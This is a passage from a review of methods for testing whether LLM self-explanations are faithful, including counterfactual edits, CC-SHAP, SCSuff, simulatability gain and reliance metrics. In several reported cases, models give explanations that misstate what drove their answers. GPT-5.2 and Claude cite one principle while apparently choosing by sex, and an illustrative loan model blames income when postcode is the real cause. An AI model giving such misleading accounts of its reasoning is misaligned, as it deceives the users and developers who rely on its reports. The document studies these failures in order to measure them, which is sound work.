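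The main findings held under both LLM judges, but one judge gave every model a higher verbalised commitment rate. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than the rates themselves. The results also mean that a good score on hints in the user's message may not carry over to an agent that reads the user's files.

### Inserting a word

Hints test a few influences that researchers choose in advance. In the *counterfactual test*, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, a program inserts an ordinary word into the input. If the answer changes, the new explanation should mention that word. The score is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations leave out.

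In an example from *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 70B read that four horses were pulling a carriage and had to decide whether the horses were scrawny. It first explained that they "could be scrawny or not". After the researchers inserted "joyous" before "horses", it explained that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny. The logic is poor, since a joyous horse can be scrawny, but the explanation does mention the word that changed the answer.

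Siegel and colleagues identified two flaws in the score. An explanation that copies out the entire input mentions every inserted word, so it gets a perfect score without explaining the answer. The score also registers only whether the answer changes, not how much its probability shifts. A word that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% counts as influential, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% doesn't.

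They replaced the yes-or-no change with the total variation distance (TVD), which adds up the changes in the probabilities of all the possible answers:

TVD = ½ × sum of |probability after − probability before|

With two possible answers, the shift from 49% to 51% has a TVD of 0.02, and the shift from 1% to 49% has a TVD of 0.48. Their score, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), is the correlation between a word's TVD and whether the explanation mentions it:

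CCT = (mean TVD of mentioned words − mean TVD of unmentioned words) ÷ (standard deviation of TVD) × √(share mentioned × share unmentioned)

Suppose four inserted words have TVDs of 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. If the explanations mention only the first two, CCT is 0.5 ÷ 0.26 × 0.5, or about 0.96. If they mention only the first and third, CCT is about 0.19.

The two scores can rank explanations in opposite orders. These are the results for Llama 2 70B when it answered first and explained afterwards:

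| Task | Influential words left out | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Commonsense multiple choice | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Which sentence defies common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The multiple-choice task has the best original score and the worst CCT score. Its explanations repeated much of the question, so they mentioned words whether or not they mattered.

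Both scores assume that an inserted word changes the answer by becoming a reason for it. The word might instead draw the model's attention to something already in the text, and the explanation could then correctly cite that instead. A program also looks for the exact word in the explanation, so it misses synonyms and credits explanations that use the word nonsensically.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, later tested 75 models and found that larger, more capable ones were consistently more faithful on scores of this kind. They also proposed phi-CCT, a simpler version of CCT that doesn't need the models' probabilities and so suits closed models, where these are unavailable. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, change whole concepts instead of single words, then check whether the explanation mentions the concepts that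 affect the answer most.

### Testing what the explanation cites

Researchers can also change the parts of the input that an explanation cites as important. Afolabi and colleagues had the models quote a passage from the medical question to support each reasoning step. They then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, compared with 23.3% when Bolla and colleagues deleted clinical concepts.

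Deletions slightly lowered accuracy for all three models, so Afolabi and colleagues' other figures don't support their further conclusion that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them. They based that conclusion on comparing the share of deletions that corrected a wrong answer with the share that made a right answer wrong. ChatGPT got 92 of the 100 questions right, so its first share came from only eight questions.

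Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, let the model choose the change. For example, they ask a model that has rejected a job applicant to edit the résumé so that it would accept the applicant. They then give the new résumé to the same model in a separate session, where it can't see its earlier answer, and check whether the decision changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models did better at this kind of task. Guiding the models with rationales in the prompt made their edits smaller and closer to what people would choose, but those edits changed the models' decisions less often.

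### Damaging the chain of thought

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so researchers can damage it and see what happens. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways:

- early answering, where they cut off the chain partway and request an answer
- added mistakes, where an LLM inserts an error and the model continues from there
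- filler, where dots replace the reasoning
- paraphrase, where an LLM rewords the start of the chain and the model writes the rest again

In the first three tests, a changed answer counts as evidence that the model used its reasoning. Paraphrasing preserves the meaning of the reasoning, so the answer should stay the same. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapts these tests to score individual chains. If a chain has five steps and the model already gives its final answer after the second, only 40% of the chain influenced the answer.

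These tests assume that the model needs its chain of thought. If someone changes "1 × 2 × 3 = 6" to "1 × 2 × 3 = 8" and the model still answers 6, it may have ignored its reasoning, or known the answer and corrected the mistake. Lanham and colleagues found that answers depended most on the chain of thought on two reasoning benchmarks, AQuA and LogiQA, possibly because the models couldn't solve those problems without it. But across tasks, this dependence was not strongly related to how much the chain of thought improved accuracy.

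Parcalabescu and Frank ran several tests on the same 11 models, with 100 examples from each of five tasks. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed each test on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 1 | 38 | 100 |
| Inserted word | 65 | 52 | 58 |
| Early answering | 53 | 27 | 0 |
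| Added mistakes | 58 | 18 | 0 |
| Filler | 57 | 27 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 47 | 71 | 100 |

GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, hardly ever changed its answer when researchers altered the hint or the reasoning chain. It therefore got a perfect score on tests that counted an unchanged answer as faithful, and zero on tests that counted a changed answer as faithful. Researchers should report how often a model's answers change alongside its faithfulness score.

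### CC-SHAP: do the same words matter for both?

Parcalabescu and Frank designed CC-SHAP to avoid hand-made edits. It compares the parts of the prompt that influenced the answer with the parts that influenced the explanation. SHAP, the tool behind the loan letters, hides different combinations of words in the prompt and measures how the probability of the output changes. This gives each word a value, and a program divides each value by the total size of all the values:

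contribution of a word = its SHAP value ÷ sum of the absolute SHAP values

An explanation contains many words, so the program repeats the calculation for each word and averages the results. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the contributions to the answer and those to the explanation.

Suppose "3", "!" and "equals" contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the answer "6". If they contribute 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 to the explanation, CC-SHAP is 0.98. If they instead contribute 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to the explanation, CC-SHAP is 0.32.

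For explanations written after the answer, the models' average scores on the task in the table ranged from −0.11 to 0.18. The words that mattered for the answer therefore had little relation to those that mattered for the explanation. But it isn't clear how high a faithful explanation should score, because a full sentence about factorials may depend on words in the prompt that a one-word answer doesn't need. CC-SHAP also ignores what the explanation says about those words. "The fever suggests an infection" and "the fever rules out an infection" might depend on the prompt in the same way.

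Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that all these tests, including their own, measure *self-consistency*, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together. A model could produce answers by one process and explanations by another and still keep them consistent. They argue that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, and that judging faithfulness requires looking inside the model. Even then, nobody has settled how much the two processes must have in common for an explanation to count as faithful.

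### SCSuff: is the explanation enough to produce the answer?

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, test whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the answer. Hint tests detect only the influences that researchers thought to plant, and CC-SHAP doesn't examine the explanation's text. Their metric, self-consistent sufficiency (SCSuff), works as follows:

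1. The model answers a question about an input and explains its answer.
2. The same model receives the explanation and writes alternative inputs that could have the same explanation.
3. The model answers the original question about each alternative.
4. A program compares these answers with the original answer.

An explanation e of the answer to input x is sufficient when, for every possible answer y:

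P(y | x) = sum of P(y | x′) × P(x′ | e) over all alternative inputs x′

The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to the original input. The right side is the average probability of y over the alternatives, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one from the explanation.

Suppose a model gives an email a 90% chance of being spam because "it promises a prize and asks for bank details". The model then writes three equally likely emails that fit this description and gives them spam probabilities of 95%, 90% and 79%. The average is 88%, close to the original 90%, so the explanation is close to sufficient. If the explanation were "the email is short and polite", the average might be 20%, and the explanation would be far from sufficient.

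SCSuff measures the difference with information theory. One common measure of this type, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, shows how such a score behaves. If P is the original distribution and Q the average over the alternatives:

divergence = sum of P(y) × ln[P(y) ÷ Q(y)] over all answers y

It is 0 when the distributions match. In the example, it is about 0.002 for the prize explanation and 1.15 for the polite one.

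Nguyen and colleagues prove that, unless an explanation fully determines the model's output, it can be sufficient for one distribution of alternative inputs and insufficient for another. For example, "It promises a prize" may be enough to identify spam in an office inbox but not in a lottery company's. The researchers let the model write the alternative inputs because these reflect its own beliefs about which inputs fit the explanation.

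This should favour the model, yet the explanations were still generally insufficient. SCSuff agreed with targeted tests where both applied. Scores were only weakly related to a model's size, accuracy or uncertainty about its answers. The weak relation to size is compatible with Siegel and colleagues' finding that larger models are more faithful, because an explanation can mention an influential word and still leave out most of what the answer depends on. Nguyen and colleagues could also use the model's internal activity to predict which explanations would score highest and lowest, which might help developers find poor explanations without running the full test.

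An uninformative explanation can meet the sufficiency condition. For example, the explanation "This email is spam because it is spam" would lead the model to write more spam, which it would then label as spam. A copy of the whole email would also pass. A high score is therefore informative only if the explanation doesn't give away the answer or repeat the input.

### Do the tests rest on false assumptions?

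Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness:

- The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning.
- The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently.

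Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of the three holds for LLMs, and that existing tests are therefore unsuitable for self-explanations.

Their objection to the model assumption is that an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, which can also distort a hint test. Suppose a hint moves 15 answers to the hinted option and chance moves another five. Even a model that acknowledged the hint every time it mattered would score only 15/20, or 75%. Parcalabescu and Frank repeated their tests three times on seven models and found that results varied widely in the older tests but very little in CC-SHAP.

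Researchers can deal with this by running each prompt many times and comparing how often the answer changes with and without the edit. The model assumption then concerns the probability of each answer instead of a single answer. Refuting an explanation requires only half of this assumption, that the same reasoning gives the same probabilities. If the explanation implies one pattern of answers and the model reliably shows another, the explanation is wrong. The other half, that the same answers imply the same reasoning, is false even for simple problems. One model may calculate 3! while another remembers the answer. Passing a test therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

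The objection to the prediction assumption is that tiny changes, such as removing a comma, can change an LLM's answer. An explanation may then fail a test for leaving out a word when any edit would have had the same effect. Researchers can correct for this by also making harmless edits and counting only the answer changes beyond those that the harmless edits cause. They can also look for patterns over many wordings. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) tests whether a model's stated reasons match its behaviour by presenting 500 choices between two profiles for each combination of five themes and four prompt variants, a total of 10,000 prompts. If removing a comma still reliably changes the answer after such checks, the comma is a real influence, and an explanation that cites only medical evidence is incomplete.

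Edited inputs can also look unnatural. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) pointed out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a text with words removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The answer may then change because the text is odd, not because the missing words mattered. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that LLMs sometimes refuse to answer such inputs, and that text written by another LLM may contain patterns the model can exploit. CC-SHAP has the same problem with unnatural inputs, since SHAP also hides parts of the prompt.

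For methods that highlight important words, a good control is to remove the same number of random words, as *ICE* (2026) does. In one film review, a method highlighted "a" and "movie", which did worse than randomly chosen words in every trial. Some tests also use more natural inputs. Siegel and colleagues kept only the 20% of insertions that an LLM judged most sensible, and Gema and colleagues compared identical text in two places.

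Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that an LLM may give the same answer after the relevant words are removed, because it relies on what it learned in training. They accept that this can be evidence of unfaithfulness. If a model's explanation attributes a diagnosis to a blood test, but the model gives the same diagnosis when the test is removed from the input, the test was probably not necessary for the diagnosis.

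A detail may be sufficient for the model's answer even if deleting it doesn't change that answer. If a patient's record mentions both insulin treatment and high blood sugar, either could be enough for a diagnosis of diabetes, so deleting one changes nothing. Such cases violate the part of the linearity assumption that each detail affects the answer independently. Researchers can catch them by also keeping one detail and removing the others. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) uses both tests to check the three factors that models name as most important. The models' rankings agreed only partly with the measured effects, and the three factors they named were not reliably the three strongest by either measure.

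## Does the explanation help someone predict the model's other answers?

If an explanation describes what led a model to its answer, reading it should help someone predict the model's answer when the question changes. *Simulatability* is how well an observer can predict a model's answers, here with the help of its explanation. To measure it, researchers show an observer a question, the model's answer and its explanation, ask the observer to predict the answer to another question, and then put that question to the model. They don't have to plant a hint or guess which word matters.

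Older studies often had the observer predict the very answer that the explanation was about. This is too easy, because explanations tend to give the answer away. Chen and colleagues instead had the observer predict GPT-4's answers to counterfactual versions of the question.

### Precision and generality

Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. To test expectations like this, Chen and colleagues had LLMs read each explanation and write counterfactuals, ten for each yes-or-no question from StrategyQA. People decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each counterfactual, and the researchers compared this with the model's actual answer:

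simulation precision = counterfactuals where the model gives the implied answer ÷ counterfactuals with an implied answer

For the explanation about birds, the counterfactual questions might be whether sparrows, penguins, ostriches and submarines can fly. The explanation implies nothing about submarines, so that question isn't counted. If the model answers yes for sparrows and no for penguins and ostriches, precision is 1/3, because only the sparrow answer matches what the explanation implies.

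An explanation could get a high precision by implying almost nothing beyond the original answer. A second score therefore measures how varied the counterfactuals are:

simulation generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of counterfactuals with an implied answer

One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of words that two questions share by the number of distinct words in both, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can penguins fly?" share one of three distinct words, so their similarity is 1/3. Every pair in the example has this similarity, so generality is 2/3. This is a rough measure, since questions on one narrow subject can still use different words.

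People don't always agree on what an explanation implies. One explanation for why monkeys don't outlive humans was that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this implied an answer to whether turtles can outlive sharks, because it shows that comparing lifespans settles such questions. Others disagreed because it doesn't include the lifespan of either animal. Chen and colleagues told annotators to judge whether the explanation logically entails an answer, filling any gaps with ordinary human knowledge. A model can therefore score lower because of a factual error. For example, a model might explain that omnivores can use chopsticks but wrongly class pigs as non-omnivores. Its answer about pigs will then contradict the one annotators infer, even though it is consistent with the model's own explanation.

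To check whether precision can detect bad explanations, the researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly and made it defend the answer it had rejected. Precision was 83.4% for normal explanations and 38.2% for these forced ones. This suggests that precision can detect an argument for the opposite answer, but it may still miss subtler errors.

On StrategyQA, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81.1% when it reasoned before answering and 83.9% when it explained afterwards. GPT-3.5 scored about 77% either way. Random guesses would be right half the time.

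Chen and colleagues were also the first to measure whether more convincing free-form explanations lead to better predictions about counterfactuals. They collected four explanations for each question, from two models and two methods, and asked people to rate their plausibility. Across the four, the correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012, or 0.021 when they compared ranks. Different people's plausibility ratings had a correlation of almost 0.4, so the ratings carried some signal. Precision was noisy because each explanation had only about six usable counterfactuals on average. That would weaken any correlation, but a strong one should still have been visible. Choosing the explanations that readers like best would therefore do little to help them predict the model's other answers.

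### How much does the explanation add?

Precision doesn't show how well the observer would have done without the explanation. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, an expert who ignores its explanations and always predicts the right answer will correctly predict 80% of its answers.

Mayne and colleagues therefore have an observer predict each answer twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The observer sees the original question and answer both times. The difference in accuracy is the gain, but its possible size depends on the starting point. An observer who is already right 70% of the time can improve by at most 30 percentage points, and in general the largest possible gain is 1 − accuracy without the explanation. Dividing the actual gain by the largest possible one gives Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

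NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, NSG is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30. Out of every 100 predictions, 30 were wrong before and 21 are wrong now, so the explanations reduced errors by 30%. This is a net figure, so the explanations might have corrected 14 predictions and made five correct ones wrong.

NSG is 1 if the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 if they don't change overall accuracy, and negative if they lower it. It becomes unstable when the observer already predicts almost every answer correctly without explanations, because small changes in accuracy then change NSG a lot. For example, a rise in accuracy from 96% to 97% gives an NSG of 0.25, and a fall from 96% to 92% gives −1.

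### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, all current in late 2025. The models chose between two options in seven datasets, deciding, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave or which people a self-driving car should spare. For most datasets, the counterfactual was another record that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age and type of chest pain. Five LLMs acted as observers for 7,000 pairs of questions.

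| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

These rows include the lowest and highest scores. On average, each of the 18 models' explanations helped predict that model's other answers. Larger Qwen models scored higher, but the closed models showed no such trend, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored highest.

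Scores varied more between subjects. NSG averaged 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so the observers would have predicted its answers better without its explanations.

No one can perfectly predict a model whose answers change from run to run. To measure this effect, the researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the NSG of an imaginary observer who always knows the model's most common answer. The observer's NSG was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the models' own explanations achieved about 35%. Randomness therefore explains only part of the shortfall.

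### Would another model's explanation do as well?

The explanations might help only because they draw attention to the facts that matter for the task. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, including a drop from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. The borrowed explanations provided roughly 90% of the benefit, so most of it depended little on which model wrote the explanation.

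The remaining difference was statistically reliable, and one case shows how it can arise. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her having joined less than two years earlier, and Claude on her low pay for someone of her age and education. In the counterfactual, she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude didn't. All five observers predicted this correctly when they saw each model's own explanation and incorrectly when the explanations were swapped.

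Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access, meaning knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the borrowed explanations came from other models explaining their own answers, not from outsiders who had studied the first model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing such outsiders in *Would this change your answer?* They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and, in a separate run, each other's. In both cases, the outsider predicted as well as the model itself. These were yes-or-no predictions, so the result doesn't rule out privileged access in written explanations. It does suggest a simpler reading of the GPT-5.2 case, that an explanation helps more when it describes the right model, even if another model could have written it.

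### When every observer gets it wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. The share of explanations that were highly misleading ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, with GPT-5.2 at 7.7%. The label is somewhat too strong, because the observers may have been wrong without the explanation too.

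In the dilemma about the car, for example, the passengers die if the car continues, and pedestrians crossing on a red signal die if it swerves. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both cited a principle of not taking active measures, then broke it when the sexes of the two groups were swapped. Both models chose to let the men die each time. A preference for sparing women would fit these answers, although one pair of questions can't establish it.

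Hidden social bias doesn't seem to explain most of the misleading cases. In the questions about income, changing someone's race, sex or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their education or occupation did. Models apparently struggle to describe how they use the facts most relevant to the task. In one of the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married manager earned over $50,000, mainly because of her occupation. It reversed its answer when she was described as Black and divorced, though its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status.

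### Do older tests lose their signal?

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests become less informative as models improve. If a hint changes a new model's answer on only 1 of 100 questions, there is only one explanation to assess, and a good score means little. Tests that look for mistakes in a model's reasoning have the same problem when mistakes become rare. Counterfactual tests should avoid this problem, because even a perfect model must change its diagnosis when the relevant symptoms change.

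The argument is sound, but hint tests still worked in 2026. Afolabi and colleagues added wrong hints to medical exam questions, and the hints misled three leading closed models most of the time. NSG may also become harder to measure as observers improve, because better observers make fewer errors for an explanation to correct.

### The score depends on the observer

Among the five observers, the stronger ones gained less from explanations. The three weaker observers predicted 65% to 68% of answers correctly without explanations and gained 11 to 12 percentage points with them. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash started at 78% to 79% and gained about five points. The difference remains after normalisation, with an NSG of roughly 34% for the weaker observers and 24% for the stronger ones. The observers largely agreed on which models' explanations were more helpful, so NSG is better suited to ranking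 models than to measuring how informative an explanation is.

Some of the gain comes from correcting the observers' tendency to expect too many changes. Without explanations, they expected the model to change its answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where it didn't. With explanations, this fell to between 12% and 20%. Mayne and colleagues count this as a benefit of the explanations. But the observers could also have improved after reading almost any text supporting the original answer, which may be one reason why borrowed explanations worked so well.

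Human observers gained much less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to counterfactuals of StrategyQA questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of that increase may come from seeing each question a second time.

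On the same task, weak LLM judges improved by about 30 percentage points and strong ones by about 15. They could also decline to make a prediction, so they may have gained partly by guessing more often. On the questions that volunteers also answered, the LLM judge made the same prediction as they did only about 60% of the time, so its gains are a poor estimate of the volunteers' gains.

The volunteers' comments show that explanations helped when GPT-4 had stated a rule that also covered the new question. One volunteer noted that school lunch programmes serve only eligible students, and inferred that GPT-4 would not say all students are guaranteed lunch. Other details distracted volunteers. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how a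 persuasive detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

### Written reasons and highlighted sentences

A developer can also explain an answer by finding which parts of the input influenced it and describing those parts in words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared this method with explanations that models write themselves. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, some of which the passage couldn't answer. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, GPT-5-mini predicted a model's answer to one question, with and without seeing an explanation of that model's answer to the other.

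A program found the most influential sentence or word by altering parts of the passage and measuring how the answer changed. It then put that text into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
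|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text, reworded by an LLM | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Having an LLM reword the influential text made it more fluent but much less useful than simply quoting the sentence. Quoting a single word didn't help either, presumably because it's hard to tell from a word without its context how the model interpreted the text.

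The large advantage of chains of thought may not hold elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between reasoning written before the answer and explanations written after it. Mayne and colleagues found that, for the Qwen 3 models, the explanation in the final response helped observers more than the reasoning trace, which was about five times as long.

Much of the benefit was not specific to the model being explained. Llama's chains of thought added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's own answers and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. They seem to have worked mainly by helping GPT-5-mini understand the passage.

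### Answers that leak into the explanation

Using a new question makes leakage less likely but doesn't prevent it. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the new question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. GPT-5-mini received a chain of thought which noted that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. This practically gives away the model's answer, which was that the passage doesn't include the date, so GPT-5-mini didn't need to know anything about how the model reasons to predict it.

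Hong and Roth also ran a test in which the explanations couldn't leak the answers. They trained smaller models to imitate each model's answers, some with its explanations as extra training material, and tested them all without explanations. Only chains of thought consistently helped. Leakage therefore probably doesn't account for all of the benefit, although the smaller models may simply have learned to answer such questions better.

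An observer can also predict the model's answers without using the explanation, by solving the task. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had LLMs predict the output of programs that classify texts, for instance by assigning a profession to a short biography. They chose texts so that the classifier was wrong about half of them. An observer who always gave the correct label would therefore score 50%. On several datasets, observers who knew only the task and the possible labels scored above 70%, apparently because they made some of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations added little to these scores, even when they differed in content. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with words like "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. Observers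 scored an average of 71.2% with either method.

Hiding the labels behind names like "Class 0" prevents observers from solving the task directly, but an explanation can then help just by revealing what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues wrote a dummy explanation that revealed only that Class 0 meant "surgeon". It beat every real method, though it contained nothing about how the classifier decides. They recommend including such a dummy in every test of this kind, along with many cases where the model is wrong and tasks that the observer can't easily solve. Their observers were fairly small LLMs without extended reasoning, and larger ones might make better use of explanations.

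### Which counterfactuals?

The choice of counterfactuals can change the result as much as the choice of observer. In Hong and Roth's study with volunteers, prediction accuracy without explanations was 82% when the new question only changed a quantity, such as "all birds" to "some birds". It was 36% when the new question reversed an assumption, such as by replacing a supposed king of France with a president. Explanations raised accuracy by six points when the new question added background facts, and lowered it by two points when GPT-3.5 wrote the question.

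Distant counterfactuals test the observer's other knowledge of the model as well as the explanation. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The counterfactual question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the observer has to know what weight it would assign to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't give. As one would expect, NSG fell when Mayne and colleagues let more features change.

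Patient and census records have a short list of features that can change, but in ordinary conversations almost any detail could affect the answer. Karvonen and colleagues had an LLM search real conversations for unexpected behaviour and run experiments to find its cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code that picks a random number, stating the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30. An observer then had to predict whether a change like this would make a large difference.

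On this harder test, three tools for reading a model's internal activity gave LLM observers no advantage over reading the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the confident, specific claims in them were often wrong. The positive results for medical and census records may therefore not apply to everyday use.

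### Does a predictive explanation have to be faithful?

Mayne and colleagues base their test on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Even if this is true, an unfaithful explanation can help too. Suppose a model refuses loans to people from certain postcodes but attributes its refusals to their low incomes. If people in those postcodes usually have low incomes, an observer who believes the explanation will predict most refusals correctly. The observer would be wrong about a high-income applicant from one of those postcodes, and that error would show that the explanation is unfaithful.

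This failure is harder to detect with counterfactuals drawn from real records, because those records contain few such applicants. Researchers could create some by changing the income but not the postcode, but such edits can produce implausible cases. Mayne and colleagues avoided them after seeing the method generate an executive on an entry-level salary. Using both kinds of counterfactual would help, as long as researchers report the results separately.

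A faithful explanation can also fail to improve predictions, even if it is easy to read. GPT-5.2 once said that it had chosen arbitrarily between two equally bad crashes. If that was true, no observer could reliably predict its next choice, and the explanation would get no credit for being faithful. Researchers could check the claim by asking the same question many times and seeing whether the answers vary.

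How much a false explanation matters depends on its use. Suppose a model refuses applications because of postcode, but its explanation cites income. A broker who only wants to predict refusals can still use the explanation as long as income and postcode are correlated. A developer who believes it and tries to make the model fairer will adjust how the model treats income, and the model will keep refusing people because of where they live.

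## Does the explanation help people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones?

Someone who gets an answer from an LLM usually has to decide whether to accept it. An explanation helps with that decision if people who read it accept more of the right answers, reject more of the wrong ones, or both. If they simply accept more answers of every kind, the explanation has made them more trusting without improving their judgement. To measure the difference, researchers give people a mixture of right and wrong answers and record which ones they accept. Three rates summarise the results:

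acceptance of right answers = right answers accepted ÷ all right answers

acceptance of wrong answers = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Suppose Maria checks 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. She accepts 72 of the right ones (90%) and 12 of the wrong ones (60%), so 12 of the 84 answers she accepts are wrong, and her false trust is 14%. If the model were right only half the time, then at the same acceptance rates she would accept 45 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and her false trust would be 30/75, or 40%. False trust therefore depends on the model's error rate as well as the reader's judgement, so comparisons are fair only if the error rate is the same.

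### Judging better or accepting more

Cai and colleagues calculated two scores from signal detection theory, d′ and c, for LLM judges. The same scores can be calculated for people. A d′ of 0 means that someone accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and a lower c means that they accept answers more readily. Maria's d′ is 1.03, and her c is −0.77.

Now suppose that, with explanations, Maria accepts 95% of right answers and 73% of wrong ones. Her d′ is still 1.03, but her c has fallen to −1.13. She accepts more answers but is no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Whether this helps her depends on how often the model is right. Her share of correct decisions rises from 80% to 81% if the model is right 80% of the time, but falls from 65% to 61% if it is right half the time. An experiment that reports only accuracy can therefore make an explanation look informative when extra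 trust would have had the same effect.

Asking people how much they rely on an AI system is a weak substitute for watching what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance and how often they followed the system's recommendations, so stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

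### What would they have answered alone?

Acceptance rates don't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. A doctor who already suspected pneumonia will accept a diagnosis of pneumonia with or without an explanation. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. They count only cases in which the first answer and the advice differed:

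relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong

Someone who always knew when to follow the AI's advice would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. The highlights raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05). RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

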